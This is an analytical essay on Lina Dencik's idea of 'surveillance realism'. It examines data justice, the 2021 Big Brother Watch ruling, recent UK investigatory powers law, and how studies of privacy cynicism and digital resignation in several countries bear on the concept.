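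The charge of individualism is weaker. *Towards data justice* describes Riseup and Autistici, activist groups that run e-mail lists and other services on their own servers, and "crypto-parties" where people teach each other to use secure tools. These are collective projects that offer working alternatives to the big companies' services, if only on a small scale. The article also mentions WhatsApp's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which protects the content of messages without requiring any skill from the user. However, it leads people to rely on large technology companies for protection, a problem that Dencik and her co-authors identify more generally.

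### Data justice

Dencik proposes data justice as a remedy. In the 2016 article, she and her co-authors defined it by asking what data-driven processes mean for people's claims to social and economic justice. They were concerned that surveillance can frighten or obstruct the people who campaign for such claims, and that institutions can use data to sort people in ways that affect their work, welfare or treatment by the police. An American consumer group called Data Justice had already been using the term since 2015 for a campaign against economic exploitation through data.

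The proposal responds to the activists who had left surveillance to specialists. ACORN, for example, had little interest in encrypting its messages, but a housing organisation might care a great deal about landlords using data to reject tenants, and could take up that issue as part of its ordinary work. Bruns (2018) reports in *Towards Data Justice in a Datafied Society* that Dencik told a conference later that year that researchers should pay less attention to algorithms and more to the people and institutions that use them. For example, she said data-driven systems appeal to police forces because the public has grown more critical of traditional policing.

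Data justice gives campaigners a better reason to cooperate than an abstract appeal to privacy, but it is less successful as an answer to the essay's own question. Dencik laments the lack of a coherent alternative to surveillance culture but does not describe one, and says she has no space to set out the proposed form of resistance in full. She doesn't say, for example, whether a just society would have an agency like GCHQ or what data it could collect. A group could also pursue data justice by demanding fairer rules for data collection, the sort of reform she criticises in others.

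### From "not acceptance" to "acceptance and resignation"

Dencik and Cable had ruled out acceptance in 2017, and Dencik doesn't explain why her essay a year later speaks of "acceptance and resignation".

The two statements are compatible if "acceptance" in the essay means only putting up with something, as people accept bad weather. But some of Dencik's other phrases imply approval. She writes that people have often internalized the justification for surveillance, that its infringement of their rights becomes "a small price to pay", and that they see it as the only legitimate response to social ills. Someone who considers a practice legitimate and worth the infringement of their rights approves of it, even if they wish it were unnecessary.

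Her use of Gramsci may have contributed to this shift. Readers of Gramsci usually take hegemony to mean winning people's consent, but in 2017 Dencik and Cable argued that the public had never given informed consent to state surveillance, and that this was part of the reason it lacked democratic legitimacy. If "surveillance realism" also covers people who have weighed the matter and accepted surveillance, finding it in a population no longer supports the claim that surveillance lacks legitimacy. The 2017 wording is narrower and more useful because it at least separates people who are resigned to surveillance from those who approve of it.

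### What would count against the argument

Dencik takes Parliament's extensions of surveillance powers as a re-assertion that there is no alternative, and she tends to treat the limits campaigners win as concessions that make the system more stable. If either outcome would confirm her theory, then these outcomes can't be used as evidence for it.

Dencik could avoid this problem by saying in advance which reforms would be fundamental. Abolishing a bulk programme, rather than regulating it, might be one. By that standard, the USA Freedom Act of 2015 was a partial counterexample, because it ended the NSA's own bulk collection of Americans' phone records, the practice that the first Snowden story had disclosed. Dencik mentions the American reform only in passing, as an attempt to curb surveillance powers. She might correctly answer that phone companies kept the records and that most of the NSA's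 other programmes continued, but American legislators had evidently been able to imagine doing without one of them.

Researchers would need a different test for Dencik's claim that alternatives become hard to imagine. They would have to ask campaigners and members of the public to describe how a country might manage without bulk data collection.

A European Court of Human Rights ruling three years after the essay partly tests the claim that resistance wins limits but not fundamentals. Civil liberties groups and journalists had complained to the court between 2013 and 2015, according to the American Society of International Law. On 25 May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber ruled that Britain's bulk interception regime had violated the right to privacy and, as Voorhoof (2021) explains in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, journalists' right to protect their sources. The headnote to *Big Brother Watch and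 Others v. the United Kingdom* lists "fundamental deficiencies", including the lack of independent authorisation.

According to Milford (2021), a barrister, the judges thought bulk interception could in principle be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. They gave states wide discretion over what kind of interception to use, but less over the safeguards, for which the judges set out eight criteria. The judgment concerned the old regime, which the 2016 Act had since replaced. The campaign group Privacy International saw "lights and shades" in the result.

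Dencik's argument, which she made before the ruling, would lead one to expect this outcome, but the outcome doesn't support her explanation. LegitEye's *UK intelligence group’s mass data interception violated right to privacy, court rules* reports that one of the judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, warned in a partly dissenting opinion that the court had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. The majority therefore knew of a more radical position and decided against it. A human rights court is also an unlikely place to look for a new way of organising society, since its job is to decide whether a state has broken the Convention.

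British law has since moved further in the direction Dencik described. The 2016 Act remains in force, and in April 2024 Parliament passed the first substantive amendments to it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Changes to the UK Investigatory Powers Regime Receive Royal Assent* (2024). Ministers can now require communications companies to notify them before making certain changes to their services, which might include stronger encryption. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* also introduced a separate category of bulk personal datasets for which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". In May 2026, new regulations amended the list of public bodies that may obtain communications data, according to Digital Policy Alert.

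CSIS's *A New Investigatory Powers Act in the United Kingdom* notes that the 2024 Act passed quickly and with little press coverage. That lack of attention is better evidence of normalization than the Act's content, because Parliament could have extended the same powers after a fierce public argument. But amendments to a long, technical statute rarely make headlines, whatever people think of surveillance.

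### Left melancholia and Dencik's reply

Dencik notes that a critic accused Fisher of "Left melancholia". The phrase, which goes back to Walter Benjamin, describes people on the left who have become more attached to their defeats than to any present chance of change. Dencik does not discuss whether the charge applies to her own argument.

Dencik's theory could add to the resignation it describes. If campaigners believe that each victory helps to entrench surveillance, they have less reason to seek the next one. But Dencik is less gloomy than this suggests. She calls the existing campaigns significant and wants to connect them with movements for social and economic justice.

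Dencik's main reply is that naming surveillance realism helps to weaken it. She argues that mass data collection looks inevitable because people with particular interests have made it look that way, and that others can challenge and rebuild what they constructed. She quotes Fisher's remark that politics needs someone to turn "the taken-for-granted into the up-for-grabs".

Dencik's reply answers the charge of despair, but it doesn't make the theory easier to test. It also proves less than she needs, because a practice that results from past choices can still be very hard to undo. Britain came to depend on cars through decisions about roads, railways and housing, but people who know this may still need a car to get to work. Her reply also implies a weaker version of Fisher's idea, because if people can recognise surveillance realism and argue their way out of it, alternatives were difficult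 rather than impossible to imagine.

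## How other researchers have used and tested the idea

Researchers often list surveillance realism as one of several names for feeling powerless over personal data. In *The Surveillance Survival Paradox*, Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin (2025) write that resignation combined with normalization may reveal a sense of surveillance realism, privacy apathy, privacy fatigue or privacy cynicism, without choosing between them. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, discusses surveillance realism separately but presents it as a result of the Snowden leaks, though the Cardiff study could not have shown that the leaks caused it.

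Philip Di Salvo translated Dencik's 2018 essay into Italian as *Il realismo della sorveglianza e le politiche dell’immaginazione* (Dencik, 2019). The translation came out a year after the Italian edition of Fisher's *Capitalist Realism*.

### Apathy, cynicism and digital resignation

The neighbouring concepts come from research on the "privacy paradox", the observation that people say they worry about privacy but keep giving their data away. Dencik instead asked why people put up with state surveillance programmes they had never signed up for.

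Hargittai and Marwick (2016), in *What Can I Really Do?*, held ten focus groups with 40 American students in the summer of 2014. The students knew more about online privacy than national samples did, and nearly all took precautions, such as using pseudonyms or keeping some subjects off the internet. But they believed that friends could expose them whatever settings they chose, and that companies would do as they liked with the data. Hargittai and Marwick call this attitude apathy and attribute it to this lack of control and to weak American privacy law. Their other phrase, "resigned pragmatism", fits better because the students still tried to protect their privacy.

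Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016), in *Privacy Cynicism*, drew on twelve focus groups held in Berlin and Frankfurt in September 2014 and ten days of online discussion afterwards. They define privacy cynicism as an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust towards online services that makes protecting one's data seem futile. They think it helps people cope, because someone who fears Facebook but wants to use it can resolve the conflict between belief and behaviour by deciding that precautions are useless. One participant said anybody who wanted to cover their digital tracks would have to drop out and live in the mountains. Hoffmann and colleagues expected cynicism mainly among people with few technical skills, but some skilled participants were cynical too, because they knew how much work real protection takes.

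Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, put more of the blame on companies. Digital resignation is their term for wanting control over one's data but feeling unable to get it. They consider this a rational response to consumer surveillance and argue that routine company practices encourage it. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) applies their idea to users of autonomous vehicles and gives complicated privacy policies and superficial controls as examples of such practices.

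| Concept | What it describes | Who collects the data | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy apathy | An attitude that people form in their social networks | Mainly companies and other users | Other people's behaviour, opaque institutions, weak law |
| Privacy cynicism | An individual's attitude and way of coping | Online services | Dependence on services that people neither trust nor control |
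| Digital resignation | A feeling that individuals have, with a social cause | Companies | Routine company practices |
| Surveillance realism | A social condition | The state at first, later companies as well | Normalization by government, the press and daily use |

Digital resignation is the closest of the three to Dencik's idea, because in both the people who collect the data help to produce the resignation. But Draper and Turow's definition covers only what people feel able to control, so someone could be digitally resigned and still imagine a better system in detail.

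Later work has blurred the distinctions in the table. Draper, Turow, Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini edited ten papers on these attitudes for the journal *Big Data & Society*, and their 2024 introduction maps resignation, apathy and cynicism as related concepts. According to the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society's *Special theme in Big Data & Society on Digital Resignation*, one of the papers extends digital resignation to public welfare. Another studies cynicism about state surveillance through the Chinese platform Weibo's compulsory display of users' locations. *Inequalities in privacy cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2024), from the same collection, examines five kinds of structural constraint on users, so even privacy cynicism is no longer a purely individual matter.

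In their handbook chapter *Privacy cynicism*, Lutz and Hoffmann (2023) still call their concept "adjacent but distinct" from surveillance realism. If the other concepts can also cover states and social causes, Dencik's differs mainly in its claim that people struggle to imagine alternatives.

### What a coping mechanism leaves out

When researchers treat surveillance realism as an individual attitude, they leave out Dencik's claim that it is a "pervasive atmosphere" that regulates what people think and do. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), for example, groups it with privacy fatigue and privacy apathy as a coping mechanism, and explains that normalization "distracts people from envisioning alternatives". People could overcome distraction by paying attention, but that wouldn't be enough to escape the atmosphere Dencik described.

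The idea of coping also fits state surveillance badly. It explains how people live with a choice they have made, such as joining Facebook despite their doubts. People did not choose to have GCHQ intercept their internet traffic, so they had no decision to justify to themselves.

Reading resignation as an individual response also leaves out the people who normalize surveillance. Teaching people to use privacy tools looks like a reasonable remedy if resignation is a way of coping. But if ministers and newspapers have helped to make surveillance seem inevitable, better skills will not change much, and the remedy has to be political.

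Dencik and Cable are partly responsible for this reading, because their evidence for a social condition is what 63 individuals told them. Treating resignation as an attitude also lets researchers measure it. In *Data Capitalism and the User*, Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini (2020) developed a questionnaire for privacy cynicism and used it in a large German survey. They found that privacy cynicism has several dimensions, which relate differently to people's worries, skills and precautions. According to Grant's (2021) summary of the paper, respondents did not consider privacy protection entirely futile.

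The German survey is about online services and does not test surveillance realism, but it suggests that Dencik and Cable were too quick to treat powerlessness and resignation as one condition. A person can feel weak against a large company and still think that precautions are worth taking. In *Revisiting the role of privacy cynicism in explaining privacy protection behavior* (2023), Masur registered a plan to repeat the survey. Researchers can't run the same kind of check on an "atmosphere" until someone specifies how to measure it.

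### Resignation in countries that protested

The studies of apathy and cynicism partly provide the German and American comparison that the Cardiff project lacked. Both teams held their discussions in 2014, a year before the Cardiff fieldwork, and without reference to Dencik's idea.

The participants sound much like the British ones. A German said that so much personal data was already online that it was too late to take it back. Many of the American students knew little about Snowden. One man of 22, like the activist from the People's Assembly in Britain, assumed that the government could find out who he was whenever it wanted.

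If Germans and Americans were resigned as well, resignation can't explain why they marched and the British did not. The comparison is rough because the German groups were discussing internet use in general, and the researchers picked out statements that matched elements of cynicism from earlier literature, so nobody can say how common the attitude was. The Cardiff study didn't count how many people were resigned either. A few thousand people can also march in a country where most have given up. Differences in campaign organisation, or the news about Angela Merkel's phone, may explain more of the contrast than differences in how resigned the three publics were.

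### Whether people could picture something else

In the American study, Hargittai and Marwick also came closer than the Cardiff researchers to asking about alternatives. They asked the students whether new technology or policies might make them feel more in control, and discussed the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. In several groups the students dismissed it as unrealistic, although the EU's highest court had just upheld it. A 21-year-old woman thought she could either leave the internet or live with surveillance, and added, "I'm not sure what the alternative is at the moment."

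Her remark is as close to surveillance realism as anything Dencik and Cable quote. The reaction to the European ruling is also a good example of "realism" in Fisher's sense, because the students ruled out something that another legal system was already doing. However, they understood the alternative well enough to reject it, and others wanted government oversight but did not expect to get it. This evidence supports Fisher's weaker claim, that people see no workable alternative, and counts against his stronger one, that they cannot even imagine one. It also concerns search engines and social media much more than intelligence agencies.

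*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) reports both unease and a sense of inevitability among members of a citizens' panel on a technology that uses fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations. Some participants called the technology "the ultimate Big Brother". Others, especially in London, thought it added little to the surveillance they already lived with, and some saw more surveillance as part of a trend already under way. Crime and surveillance provoked some of the strongest reactions, but participants rarely made them priorities for research.

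This looks like surveillance realism, but the panel did not test the idea, and its task could also explain the result. The organisers asked for research priorities, and someone worried about surveillance may well want a law against it rather than a study of it.

### Smartphone users in China

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, object that surveillance realism, like privacy fatigue and privacy cynicism, describes people who already know about the risks but does not explain how they came to recognise those risks.

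For their own study, they interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and returned to them in 2017, 2020 and 2023, when 25 were still taking part. At first, participants thought an app asked for permission to use their location or contacts because it needed that data to function. They noticed the tracking when advertisements and recommendations began to reflect what they had done elsewhere. They then became more careful and tried tactics such as keeping separate accounts.

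Resignation came last, when participants realised that AI systems could combine ordinary traces, such as locations and voice recordings, to infer who they were and what was happening in their lives. Refusing a single permission then seemed to make little difference, and a permission they had granted years before for a simple task now looked like a source of data for profiling.

The objection is fair to the Cardiff study, whose researchers spoke to each person once. It is less fair to Dencik's 2018 essay, which uses Turow's work on loyalty cards to explain how people get used to data collection. But the loyalty card example explains how people stop noticing data collection, whereas the Chinese participants became resigned after noticing more of it.

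Dencik hopes that showing people how surveillance works and who benefits from it will weaken their resignation. That should work if the resignation comes from habit, but if it comes from learning how much others can infer about them, the same information could make it worse. Each explanation may be true of different people, so a campaigner would want to know which one fits their audience.

The Chinese study can't settle this. Meng and colleagues found their participants through personal networks and referrals, and the same researcher kept in touch with them between interviews. Talking about privacy four times with someone they knew may have made them more alert to it than other smartphone users. The study is also about apps and platforms, so it provides little evidence about attitudes to the Chinese state, and it was not designed to find out whether participants could imagine alternatives.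 Still, it is the only one of these studies in which researchers observed people becoming resigned. In the others, participants were already resigned, and the researchers had to guess how that had happened.

### Memories of worse surveillance

Kalmus and colleagues use Dencik's term only once, when reviewing earlier work, but their study is relevant to whether people who have lived under a different system see the present one differently. In autumn 2020 they surveyed 3,221 internet users in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden, some born in 1946–53 and others in 1988–95, and in 2021 they interviewed 71 people from the same age groups. The older Estonians had grown up under Soviet rule and the older Portuguese under a dictatorship that fell in 1974.

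Among the older Estonians, 60% knew or had heard of someone whom the authorities had stopped from doing something, such as travelling abroad or entering university, because of information they held about that person. The figure was 45% for older Portuguese and 18% for older Swedes. In the interviews, several Estonians who had suffered most under the Soviets were the most relaxed about surveillance today. Kalmus and colleagues call this the "surveillance survival paradox", in which people who came through a dangerous regime regard the present one as harmless by comparison.

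The survey gives the paradox only limited support. Experience of state surveillance did not predict tolerance of it in any of the three countries. Older people were more tolerant of state surveillance than younger people in all three, including Sweden, which had not been a dictatorship. Kalmus and colleagues suggest that older Swedes remember living near the Soviet Union, but the attitudes that usually come with age are a simpler explanation.

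The older Estonians' comparison with a worse past resembles the defence of unequal societies that Badiou described, but they drew it from their own memories of the other system. Most of them did not seem uneasy about present-day surveillance, so surveillance realism describes them poorly. Those who trusted the authorities also tended to be more tolerant of state surveillance, which looks more like consent than resignation. This fits the British polls in which people over 60 were much more likely than the young to approve of GCHQ's cable-tapping.

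Younger participants were more tolerant of companies, but for different reasons. Jenny, a young Swede, said "there's nothing I can do", because she needed her phone for work. Sigrid, a young Estonian, thought the benefits of the platforms probably outweighed the harm. Kalmus and colleagues describe young people as resigned to data collection "as a trade-off for countless benefits", but this treats two attitudes as one. Sigrid had made a trade-off and was fairly content with it, while Jenny did not think she had a choice.

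The article also mentions two arrangements that bear on what people can imagine. Estonians can use an official data tracker to see which organisations have used their data. In 2022 the Portuguese data protection authority prohibited telecoms companies from retaining customers' location and traffic data. This went further than the American reform of 2015, which left phone records with the companies. At least in Portugal, then, officials could imagine doing without one kind of bulk retention.

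### Campaigners who kept their alternative to themselves

Aradau and McCluskey (2021), in *Making Digital Surveillance Unacceptable?*, offer a different explanation of why critics of surveillance, like those Dencik heard at the LSE, seldom oppose it outright. They interviewed people involved in the cases against Britain at the European Court of Human Rights and studied the submissions and hearings. One interviewee said in 2020 that campaigners had stopped discussing whether mass surveillance was wrong in itself and kept repeating that it needed more safeguards. The interviewee still wanted to criticise mass surveillance itself, "but it's just so hard to escape."

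Part of the difficulty was legal. Privacy and freedom of expression are qualified rights, so a state may interfere with them for purposes such as national security if the interference is lawful and necessary. Campaigners who went to court therefore had to argue about safeguards and proportionality.

Aradau and McCluskey also point to how the British government and campaigners used numbers. They borrow the French sociologist Luc Boltanski's idea that a public argument carries more weight when it concerns people in general than when it seems to concern only a few. The government argued that surveillance protected the whole community but really affected only a small number of people, because its agencies filtered and discarded most of what they intercepted. Campaigners replied that surveillance affected everyone, but struggled to get this accepted. Sir David Omand's distinction between collecting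 data and looking at it also turned a complaint on behalf of the whole population into one on behalf of a few suspects.

This supports Dencik's view that critics had to accept the government's terms to get a hearing, but it is harder to reconcile with her claim about imagination. Many of the organisations had opposed bulk powers outright after the Snowden leaks, so they had an alternative in mind and knew what they were leaving out when they went to court. Aradau and McCluskey can explain this restraint by the limits on what the organisations could usefully say in court, without supposing a failure of imagination.

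Dencik could answer that the two are connected. If campaigners stop calling for an end to bulk data collection, the public will rarely hear the idea, and eventually many people may not think of it. This is plausible, and a researcher could test it by giving some people the case for abolition and others only the case for safeguards, then asking both groups how a country might manage without bulk collection.
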